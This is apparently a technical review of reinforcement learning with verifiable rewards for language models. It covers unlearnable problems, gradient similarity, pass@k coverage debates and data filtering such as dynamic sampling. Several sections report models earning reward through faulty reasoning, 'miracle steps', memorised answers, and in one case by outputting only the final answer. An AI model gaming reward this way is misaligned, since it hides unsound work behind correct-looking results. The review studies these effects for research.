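Another possibility is that training on incorrect rollouts cancels out training on correct ones, because the two often share many lines. Chen and colleagues compared the weight changes from each kind of rollout. At the start of training, the changes pointed in similar directions for all hard problems. They later came to oppose each other on the learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones.

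### Gradient similarity

In some tasks, the number of successes alone can predict whether a model learns. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models, with 1.3 to 85 million parameters, on a puzzle in which the right action was rare. They could predict whether a run would learn the action from the expected number of groups containing a success. When that number was about 35, the run had an even chance of learning it. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all, so successes on different puzzles seem to have contributed to one shared skill. If a mathematics problem shares little with the others, the model has to learn it from successes on that problem alone.

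Gradient similarity is a way to measure this sharing. A problem's gradient specifies how to change each of the model's weights to make correct rollouts on that problem more likely. The similarity of two gradients, g₁ and g₂, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

A value of 1 means both problems need the same change, 0 means the changes are unrelated, and a negative value means they conflict. This value plays the same role as c in the earlier model of two problems that share weights.

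Chen and colleagues took 100 problems from each group, sampled 1,000 rollouts per problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, and averaged the gradients of each problem's correct rollouts. To save computation, they added a small set of weights to the model and computed gradients only for these weights, after checking that the results closely tracked those for the full model.

The easy problems had very similar gradients, with similarity above 0.7. The unlearnable problems' gradients had low similarity to those of the other groups and even to one another, and this was still true after 50 training steps. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where even the easy problems mostly scored below 0.6. The low similarity suggests that training on the other problems does little for the unlearnable ones. It could also explain why equalizing the number of successes left a gap, because learnable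 problems would still benefit from one another's updates.

Part of the difference is a measurement error, however. A gradient averaged over a few rollouts contains a lot of noise, which makes two gradients look less alike than they are. If K is the number of correct rollouts behind each gradient, and r is the squared length of the noise in one rollout's gradient relative to that of the true gradient, the measured similarity is roughly

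true similarity / (1 + r/K)

In the tests by Chakma and colleagues, a typical unlearnable problem had 8 correct rollouts out of 200, and a typical easy one had 65. If r were 10, the measured similarity would be the true similarity divided by 2.25 for unlearnable problems and by 1.15 for easy ones. Easy problems would then look almost twice as similar to one another as unlearnable problems do, even if the true similarities were equal.

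Chakma and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.33 between the easy and unlearnable groups. When they used 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% interval 1.26 to 1.88), so a real difference remains, at least among the problems they could compare. Only 28 of their 71 unlearnable problems had 11 correct rollouts, and those were the easier ones. The original study sampled five times as many rollouts per problem, so noise should have distorted its results less, though in the same direction.

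### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Some rollouts that count as successes contain no valid solution. In one training problem from Chen and colleagues' study, a babysitter earns $1 for the first hour, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, after which the cycle repeats, and the model must find the pay for 39 hours. Six full cycles pay $126 and the last three hours pay $6, for a total of $132. In one rollout, the model added up the first eight hours incorrectly, added two invented payments of $11 to get $44, and multiplied by 3 for no stated reason. The result was $132, so the rollout earned full reward.

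To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in correct rollouts from 0 to 5. Before training, the grades were substantially lower for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones, and the gap grew during training. Reasoning on learnable problems improved early, but on many unlearnable ones it stayed poor.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in larger models. The researchers used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in rollouts with correct answers from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It flagged 20 to 40% of these rollouts, most often on problems that the model producing them rarely got right. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose but the flagged share stayed near 30%. Treating flagged rollouts as failures slowed early progress but led to higher scores on AIME 2024, which suggests that rewarding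 them eventually does harm.

Grades from a model call for some caution because, as Ding and colleagues found, many models grade too strictly, for example by counting an unsimplified fraction as an error. This would raise the share of "faulty" solutions on all problems, but it would explain the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems only if harmless flaws were more common on the unlearnable ones.

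In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used human annotators to study a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards for correct final answers. They found 32 problems on which every correct answer in 32 attempts came from unsound reasoning. Sometimes the model generalized from a few cases or made an error that happened not to affect the answer. Other times it stated the correct result after a derivation that didn't lead to it, which the researchers call a "miracle step".

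Memorized answers probably account for some of these cases. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems it had answered correctly through other kinds of faulty reasoning. Blind guessing is unlikely to do this well, since many of the answers were formulas or large numbers.

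Training can reinforce faulty reasoning more than valid reasoning even when valid reasoning is more likely to reach the correct answer, which is the condition set in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Suppose that out of 1,000 rollouts, one reasons correctly, five jump to a memorized correct answer, and the rest fail. Valid reasoning then succeeds every time, while faulty reasoning, including the memorized answers, succeeds only 0.5% of the time, so the condition holds. But five of the six successes come from the memorized answer. If the policy chooses among these three options with a separate logit for each, plain policy gradient raises the logit of the memorized answer five times as fast as that of the valid solution. The pass rate then rises mostly because the model recites the memorized answer more often.

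### Training on one hard problem at a time

Training on problems with the same measured pass rate can affect a model very differently. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single MATH problem each, repeated throughout the run. The model had solved ten of these problems in all eight rollouts, ten in some and ten in none. The paper then tested each copy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems on which the untrained model scored 64.0%.

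All 20 copies trained on a problem from the first two groups beat that score. Among the ten problems with no successes in eight rollouts, one turned out to have a pass rate of 43% when training began, so its label was just bad luck. The other nine started at 2% or less, and their results varied widely:

| Pass rate on the training problem | Number of problems | MATH-500 score after training |
|---|---|---|
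| Stayed at 0% | 3 | 62.8–64.0% |
| Rose to at least 98% | 6 | 48.0%, 59.2%, 61.8%, 66.2%, 67.6%, 70.2% |

Six of the nine could therefore be "learned", in the sense that the model came to give the expected answer almost every time. Repeating one problem throughout a batch gives it far more attempts per step than normal training does, so even very rare successes soon appear. But three of the six runs made the model worse at other problems, one of them by 16 points.

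For example, the model earned its reward on one geometry problem by writing only the answer, 40, with no reasoning. Training on that problem shortened its average response from 511 tokens to 46 and cut its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so response length could serve as an early warning.

Wrong answer keys also contributed. In one harmful problem, the correct answer was $574, the total cost of pills over 14 days, but the key listed $41, the cost for one day.

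### Similar problems and subproblems

When a model produces too few good solutions to a problem, practice on related problems might teach it the missing skill. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write five similar problems for each unlearnable problem and break the original into subproblems. They checked the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained the models on the unlearnable problems together with the similar problems, the subproblems or both.

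The models learned the subproblems faster than the original learnable problems, but this hardly helped them with the unlearnable ones. They made small gains on the unlearnable problems after about 60 steps, but pass@16 on validation problems had been falling since step 20, so they were probably memorizing. Adding the unlearnable problems only after training on all the others did not help either, although the same approach had helped with medium and hard graphs in the graph puzzle.

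Even nearly identical problems could have quite different gradients. One unlearnable problem asks for the positive integer x that satisfies

x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379²

The left side equals (x² + 3x + 1)², so x² + 3x + 1 = 379 and x = 18. Some of GPT-5's versions of the problem changed only the letter and the number being squared, yet the reported gradient similarity was just 0.30. Chen and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model handles the original problem in an unusual way. A simpler possible explanation is that the model found 18 by trial and error or by a lucky mistake. The gradient of that rollout would then have little to do with the method the two problems share.

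Two other experiments had more success with related problems, but neither contradicts this result. In one, Lu and colleagues put worked subproblems in gpt-oss-120b's prompt. This shows that a much larger model can use a subproblem while reading it, but not that training on subproblems would have had the same effect.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training on hard problems rewritten backward, with the answer revealed and one of the numbers in the question hidden. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 30.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 31.9% after training on the original problems, and 36.9% after training on the rewritten ones. But the benchmarks measure general skill, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to solve the original hard problems.

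### Are the model's representations at fault?

A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes its input. Chen and colleagues argue that low gradient similarity, poor reasoning and the failure of related problems are all signs of flawed representations that reinforcement learning can't easily repair. But they didn't examine the representations directly, and all three observations would also follow if most of the successes were accidents. Different accidents would produce unrelated gradients, the reasoning would be poor by definition, and the model would learn nothing useful from extra copies of those successes.

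These explanations can overlap, since a model that encodes a problem badly will probably solve it only by accident. The imitation experiment favors the explanation that the model has a deeper weakness, but only if the solutions the model copied were sound. Training the same model on solutions that people had checked line by line would help distinguish the two explanations.

A comparison of models with different earlier training gives the representation hypothesis some support. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had made by mid-training Llama on another 20 billion tokens. Mid-training is an extra stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning, usually on selected text. For each model, Chen's team measured how similar the gradients of hard problems were to those of 500 randomly chosen MATH problems. Similarity was consistently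 higher in both OctoThinker models.

The extra training evidently changed how the model learns from hard problems, but better representations are only one possible explanation. The OctoThinker models' gradients would also look more similar if the models solved these problems more often, or if more of their correct answers came from sound reasoning, because either would reduce the noise. The comparison also covers the models only before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that either OctoThinker model would learn problems that the original Llama could not.

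The effect of model size is also an open question, because none of the models in these unlearnability experiments had more than 3 billion parameters. The share of unlearnable problems was lower for Qwen2.5-3B than for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the larger model trained on a different problem set and had twice the share of problems with no success in at least one run. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to train both models on the same problems and match them by starting pass rate.

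## Whether the starting model limits what training can reach

Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that the policy has already produced, so it seems natural that the base model should limit what training can reach. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, partly because they use the same words for three different claims:

- The trained model cannot produce a solution to which the base model gives zero probability.
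- The trained model does not solve problems that the base model fails in all of k rollouts, for some stated k.
- Training cannot teach the model to solve such problems at any affordable cost.

The claim about zero probability is true but rules out almost nothing. A language model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero for a finite score. *The Invisible Leash* points out that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing. Even a program that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would write any given 1,000-token solution about once in 10^5,176 attempts.

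Sampling settings can make a solution's probability exactly zero, though. Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%, and discards the rest before each draw. The model can't produce a solution that needs a discarded token unless the setting is changed.

Experiments can test the claim about k rollouts, and the answer depends on k. The claim about learning time requires a theory of how that time depends on the starting pass rate.

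### When the base model catches up

The dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models as many attempts at each problem as models trained with reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and ran smaller comparisons on code and on problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

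They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 held out for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

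Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's score on held-out problems rose 3 points with one attempt per problem but fell more than 4 points with 256 attempts. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, fell even on the training problems.

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, but failed four that the starting model had solved. From results like these, they conclude that the starting model sets an upper limit on the trained model's reasoning ability.

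Some of their results are less one-sided. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, all six versions beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three also beat it on the held-out competition problems. The margins are tiny, at most 1.2 points, but the base model already solves 96.2% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts, so the trained versions had almost no room to improve on that benchmark.

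Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score, since it gets hundreds of chances to hit a small whole number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful rollouts for AIME 2024 problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. For the base model, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one rollout with correct reasoning, compared with four of six for the trained model. Their standard seems fairly generous. In one rollout they present as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel in the subtraction, so the final answer is right. The method is sound, but the rollout is weaker evidence than a derivation without errors.

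Another argument rests on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model would have predicted every token with certainty. The trained model's responses to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, within the range of the base model's own more typical responses. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the base model could already have written them. But perplexity is an average per token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 therefore has a probability of about 1 in 10^79. The low perplexity shows that the trained model writes in a style familiar to the base model, but finding out how often the base model would reach a correct answer requires sampling its responses and counting the correct ones.

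### Longer training and the count of gains and losses

These training runs may have been too short. The best-known test of this is ProRL, a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models from NVIDIA. Its developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO for much longer than usual. To keep the policy exploring, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model so that the penalty did not keep pulling the policy back to its starting point. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the developers reported solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest.

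Four of ProRL's developers then helped write *The Invisible Leash*, which tests the models with far more attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per problem for most tasks. It counts the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only the base model solved. The last two columns here follow from its counts:

| Trained model | Parameters | Newly solved | Lost | Share of previously unsolved problems now solved | Share of previously solved problems lost |
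|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Nemotron | 7 billion | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Nemotron | 14 billion | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2 (256 attempts) | 1 billion | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Newly solved problems made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes, except for OLMo-2, where they made up 10%.

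The 2% figure looks worse than it is, because the base models had already solved most of the problems and few were left to discover. Most of the trained models gained a larger share of the problems their base models had missed than they lost of the problems their base models had solved. The gains are small by either measure. Many of the remaining problems are also a poor test of reasoning, since the collection includes questions of factual recall.

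Resampling causes some of the crossings. If training had changed nothing, a second set of rollouts would show about as many gains as losses, so only the difference between the two counts needs explaining. ProRL lost 175 problems and gained 48, a gap far larger than chance would produce. The imbalances for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2 could easily be due to chance.

The overall count combines very different tasks. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL v1 raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On three tasks, including a harder version of graph coloring, the trained model was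 still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. Of the 48 problems that ProRL v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

Training for longer doesn't seem to help coverage. *The Invisible Leash* also follows a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. After 30 steps, the model could solve 13 olympiad problems that it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve 22 that it previously could. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places such losses mainly among problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where it has some ability to lose but produces few correct answers for training to reinforce.

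However, training can raise accuracy without these losses. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same problems with two different methods, imitating worked solutions maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks used in *The Invisible Leash*, while DAPO reduced it on four. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a model's weights and moves toward those that score well. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 base models overtook the versions trained by reinforcement learning as the number of attempts increased, but not those trained by evolution strategies.

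### Better reliability on the same problems

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, a simpler method might work as well. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many rollouts, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same training problems and checker. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report a count, sum or median.

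GRPO beat imitation of the model's own correct rollouts by 8 to 11 points on 300 new problems. Imitation barely changed accuracy when the model always chose its most probable token, although Chaudhry tuned imitation over 27 runs and didn't tune GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in eight rollouts. On these, the GRPO model trained on mixed difficulties reached 58%, up from 29%. The imitation data contained few hard examples because most of the model's correct rollouts were on easier problems. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct rollouts came from hard problems. Repeating the imitation three times with fresh rollouts recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead.

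With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 98% of a sample of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7%. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO improved reliability without improving coverage. The improvement in reliability is well supported and doesn't seem trivial, since imitation did not achieve it. The experiment provides little evidence about coverage, because the base model left only two problems unsolved.

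### When the trained model stays ahead

A fair test of coverage needs a task on which the starting model still fails often after hundreds of attempts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, provide one. They trained models to translate a programming problem from English into a formal specification, a precise statement in the language Lean of which outputs are correct. They first had Qwen3.8-27B imitate about 19,500 examples and then applied reinforcement learning to problems that were not among those examples. Both versions then attempted 300 held-out problems up to 256 times each:

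| Result within 256 rollouts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 256 |
| Only the model trained by reinforcement learning solved it | 33 |
| Only its starting model solved it | 1 |
| Neither model solved it | 10 |

The starting model solved 85.7% of the problems within 256 attempts each, while the trained model solved 88.2% within eight. Resampling could not plausibly produce a split of 33 to 1. At least for this task, training enabled the model to solve problems that the starting model failed in 256 attempts, contrary to the claim that it never does.

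The starting model might catch up with the trained model with more attempts. The last three doublings of its attempts, ending at 256, added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If each further doubling added a third less than the one before, the starting model would level off near 91%, below the trained model's 96.3%. But three gains are too few for a reliable forecast, and the starting model may well solve some of the 33 problems about once in a thousand attempts.

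Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary RLVR. The reward gave partial credit for specifications that passed some of the checks, so the model could learn from groups in which no rollout fully succeeded. The checks also included other language models acting as judges, which make mistakes. Experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed. A problem with one accepted answer in 256 attempts may therefore not be solved at all, although this affects both models' counts.

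Several other comparisons favor the trained model. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained on competitive programming solved about 73% of problems within 256 attempts and kept a substantial lead over its starting model. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), on one category of tasks that require tools, the trained model was slightly worse with one attempt and 4 points better with 64, the reverse of the usual crossing. Both papers also say that the trained model solves problems its starting model can't solve however many attempts it gets, but tests with 256 and 64 attempts can't establish that.

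*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between the base and trained models in a controlled setting with synthetic problems. On the hardest problems, the base model almost never produced a complete solution even in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model reliably solved them within 16.

Results for the base and trained models are closer on competition mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave 1,024 attempts at each problem to Qwen3-14B-Base and to a version of it trained on mathematics. The base model solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the trained model solved 25. On AIME 2025, the base model solved 23 and the trained model again solved 25. These two-problem differences favor a different model each year and are too small to show that either model can solve more.

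Lucky guesses are a particular danger with so many attempts. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a different objective solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO version solved in 4,096 attempts. The evidence is 15 correct rollouts out of 12,288, or 4,096 for each problem. A model that guessed uniformly among AIME's thousand possible answers would be right about 12 times. The paper shows that the base model assigns very low probability to these 15 rollouts, but that doesn't establish that their reasoning is valid.

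### How the cost depends on the starting pass rate

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a theorem about how much training a simplified language model needs. The model writes responses of N tokens, each chosen from V possibilities, and every problem has exactly one correct response. A fixed function converts the problem and the text so far into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights that turn those numbers into scores for the next token. The theorem assumes that some choice of weights scores each correct token above every wrong one by a margin of at least γ, so a perfect model exists and training only has to find it.

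Let α be the probability that the base model writes the correct response. For problems with at least this probability, the number of reward checks needed to bring the error rate down to ε is, ignoring logarithmic factors, about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The term 1/α is the average number of attempts per success, and the two-outcome model of how rare success slows learning gave the same dependence on the starting pass rate. The compute needed for training rises steadily as the starting pass rate falls. Below a certain pass rate it exceeds the budget, but a larger budget lowers that threshold.

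Training needs far more attempts on problems for which the base model does no better than random typing. For these, α is about V^(−N), so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the response. With V = 32 possible tokens and a response of N = 128 tokens, about 10^193 attempts are needed. In a synthetic experiment of this size, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^(−12) for 4 of 32 types of problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained on about four million rollouts with a reward for the final result. None of those four types improved, though other types that had started with a higher probability did.

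A few such problems are enough to limit average performance. Suppose the base model has a reasonable chance on 95% of problems and can only guess on the rest. A moderate amount of training can bring the error rate down to about 5%, but going much lower means learning some of the remaining problems, which takes an exponential amount of training. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with access only to final rewards and the base model can do substantially better. A better pretraining method would not remove this limit unless it also had more labelled examples.

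Rewarding individual steps removes this limit. If a checker indicates after each token whether the response is still correct, the model can find the first token by trying at most about V possibilities, keep it, and move on to the second. The number of attempts is then proportional to N × V instead of V^N, or 4,096 instead of 10^193 in the example. With these rewards, the average probability of a correct response rose for the same four types of problem. However, the theorem assumes a perfect checker of partial solutions, and the usual test in mathematics checks only the final answer.

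The exponential barrier is also a worst case. The proof constructs a collection of problems in which, by implication, learning the accessible ones doesn't help with the rest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for signs of the barrier in a real model by comparing Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500, and found some problems that neither model solved. But they sampled only 64 rollouts per problem, so the pass rate on those problems could still be as high as 4.6%, far above what random typing would achieve. Real problems also tend to share steps, so learning some can help with others, and α need not stay at its initial value.

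### How reliable steps add up to new solutions

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Its pass rate is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the pass rate becomes 0.9^10, or 35%. The model has learned no new step. Longer problems make the effect more dramatic:

| Steps | Pass rate at 60% per step | Pass rate at 90% per step | pass@256 at 60% per step | pass@256 at 90% per step |
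|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% | 0.9% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 4% | 0.006% | nearly 100% |

With 30 steps, the base model would need about 4.5 million attempts per success, so the problem would appear unsolvable in any practical test. After training, the model would solve it about once in 24 attempts. Someone could say that training had only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, or that it had given the model a new ability to solve the whole problem. Both descriptions are correct, and I think much of the dispute is over whether to measure single steps or solved problems.

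The model never solves the 30-step problem, so it can't learn the better steps there, but it can learn them from shorter problems that use the same steps. At the same reliability per step, it solves a three-step problem 22% of the time, which gives GRPO enough correct answers to learn from. The implicit curriculum on mixed lengths worked this way, as did the medium graph puzzles that made the hard ones learnable.

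The result is different when the model almost never finds one of the ten steps, perhaps an unusual substitution. If its success rate on that step stays at one in a thousand while the other nine improve from 60% to 90%, the pass rate rises almost 40-fold but only reaches 0.04%, which is still too low to put the problem within practical reach.

The calculation also assumes that the model knows which steps to take and in what order. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests this separately from the ability to carry out the steps, by measuring whether a model can do each step in isolation and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In synthetic tasks with three small models, some versions performed every step reliably but still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution during training. After a little supervised practice at combining steps, the models occasionally succeeded,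 and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. If the steps had been independent, performing each one reliably would have been enough to produce complete solutions, so choosing and ordering steps must be a separate skill.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine steps, when success is not too rare. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), which had not been part of their earlier training, and the skill carried over to new cases.

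This argument fits the pattern of results better than a fixed limit does. A valid Lean specification has to satisfy many requirements at once, and compilation errors in the 27-billion-parameter model's training rollouts fell from 49% to 15.5%. Removing one common cause of failure can raise the pass rate on many problems. By contrast, Qwen models already solve most of the competition mathematics benchmark problems in a few hundred attempts, and the remaining problems are more likely to need an idea the model lacks. That last point is a conjecture, since none of these comparisons measured the reliability of single steps before and after training.

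### Model sizes and missing data

The before-and-after comparisons of coverage described here involve models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most are Qwen models, and many of the tests are competition mathematics. Some of the starting models were only pretrained, while others, including those behind ProRL and the Lean experiment, had already been trained to imitate thousands of solutions. What counts as new depends on which of these stages the final model is compared with.

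For larger systems, developers mostly publish average scores, which don't show which problems a model learned to solve or stopped solving. The closest per-problem evidence is the MagicBeanStalk experiment with gpt-oss-120b, which retested problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts. Eight rollouts are too few to distinguish a pass rate of 5% from one in a million.

The compute needed for testing is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For the Lean comparison, 256 attempts at each of 300 problems would take 76,800 rollouts per model, whereas the reinforcement learning run that produced the 27-billion-parameter model used about 363,000.

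## Filtering problems and spending more samples on hard ones

When every rollout for a problem fails, a training system can replace the problem in the batch with another or keep sampling until a rollout succeeds. Many open training recipes filter out these problems because filtering is simple and makes each update more informative, but the model then learns nothing from the problems that were dropped. Extra sampling can let the model learn from them, but the average number of samples needed for one success is inversely proportional to the pass rate.

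### Dynamic sampling

The best-known filter comes from *DAPO* (2025), an open training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University built around Qwen2.5-32B. Its developers noticed that as training went on, the model solved more and more problems in every rollout. Those groups have zero advantages, so fewer problems contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. The remedy, dynamic sampling, removes zero-success groups as well:

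1. Draw a batch of 512 problems and sample 16 rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Check the answers and discard every group in which all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong.
3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer. If the buffer isn't full, draw more problems and repeat.
4. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages within each group and update the policy.

Dynamic sampling generates a group's rollouts before discarding it as useless, so it saves only the computation of training on them and has to generate more groups to fill the batch. If a share u of the groups is all right or all wrong, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − u) times as many groups, or about 2.1 times as many at the 51.3% that Zhu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B. The DAPO paper argues that the extra rollouts need not add much time, because a few very long responses usually determine how long each round of generation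 lasts.

They added dynamic sampling last, after four other changes to GRPO, and it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five changes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight responses, found that dynamic sampling raised the quantity the algorithm optimizes but not the model's accuracy, and that it required more sampling. The researchers suggest that the filter may remove a problem's correct responses and leave only inferior ones. The procedure above keeps or drops whole groups, so it can't do this, and the researchers may have tested a slightly different procedure.

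*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises an objection that is more relevant to hard problems. When every problem gets the same number of rollouts, all the rollouts for a hard problem nearly always fail and the filter drops it, so training concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. This describes the outcome correctly, but GRPO has the same bias without the filter. A group with no successes would have contributed nothing anyway, and the filter keeps a hard problem that does produce a success. Each problem therefore supplies as many useful groups per rollout with dynamic sampling as without it.

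*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) presents a method meant to correct the imbalance among the groups that remain after filtering. The method keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct rollouts on hard problems. It was tested on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The extra weight can't help with a problem until at least one rollout solves it.

### Stricter and longer-lasting filters

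A filter does more harm when it also discards groups with a rare success or stops the system from retrying a problem.

Published recipes often use the lowest possible threshold. Like DAPO, a training recipe from NVIDIA discards only groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, the Olmo 3 team used a GRPO variant with active sampling, which is related to dynamic sampling. Others set a target range. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that keeps a problem only if its measured pass rate is above 20% and below 80%, which means two or three successes in the five rollouts they sampled per problem.

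The probability that a problem survives follows from its pass rate:

| Pass rate | DAPO's rule, 16 rollouts | DAPO's rule, 5 rollouts | Two or three successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 94% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 41% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.001% |

At a pass rate of 0.01, about one in 20 groups of five rollouts contains a success, and the band discards 98% of those groups because they contain only one success. The hard problem loses almost all of the little signal it had. A band that looks moderate can be very strict when the groups are small.

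Some filters reduce generation by choosing which problems to skip before sampling any answers. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes one called GRESO, which will probably skip a problem if its earlier groups of rollouts were all right or all wrong. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 fails all 16 rollouts 85% of the time, so it soon has the same history as an impossible one. Because GRESO skips such problems with some probability rather than always, it can still sample them occasionally and detect whether training on other problems has made them easier to solve.

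Filtering the data once, before training starts, removes that chance. It also requires rollouts for the entire collection, which takes a lot of compute, so developers are tempted to use few per problem. With eight, they will discard 43% of the problems that the model solves one time in ten, because all eight attempts fail. Measuring pass rates more accurately would reduce such mistakes but wouldn't show which rarely solved problems are worth keeping. Duan combined the pass rate with several other signals, including the probability the model assigned to a correct solution, and still accounted for at most 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 24% for the other.

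The one real advantage of permanent removal is that it gets rid of most problems with wrong answer keys. A method that samples hard problems more heavily will draw the most samples for those problems.

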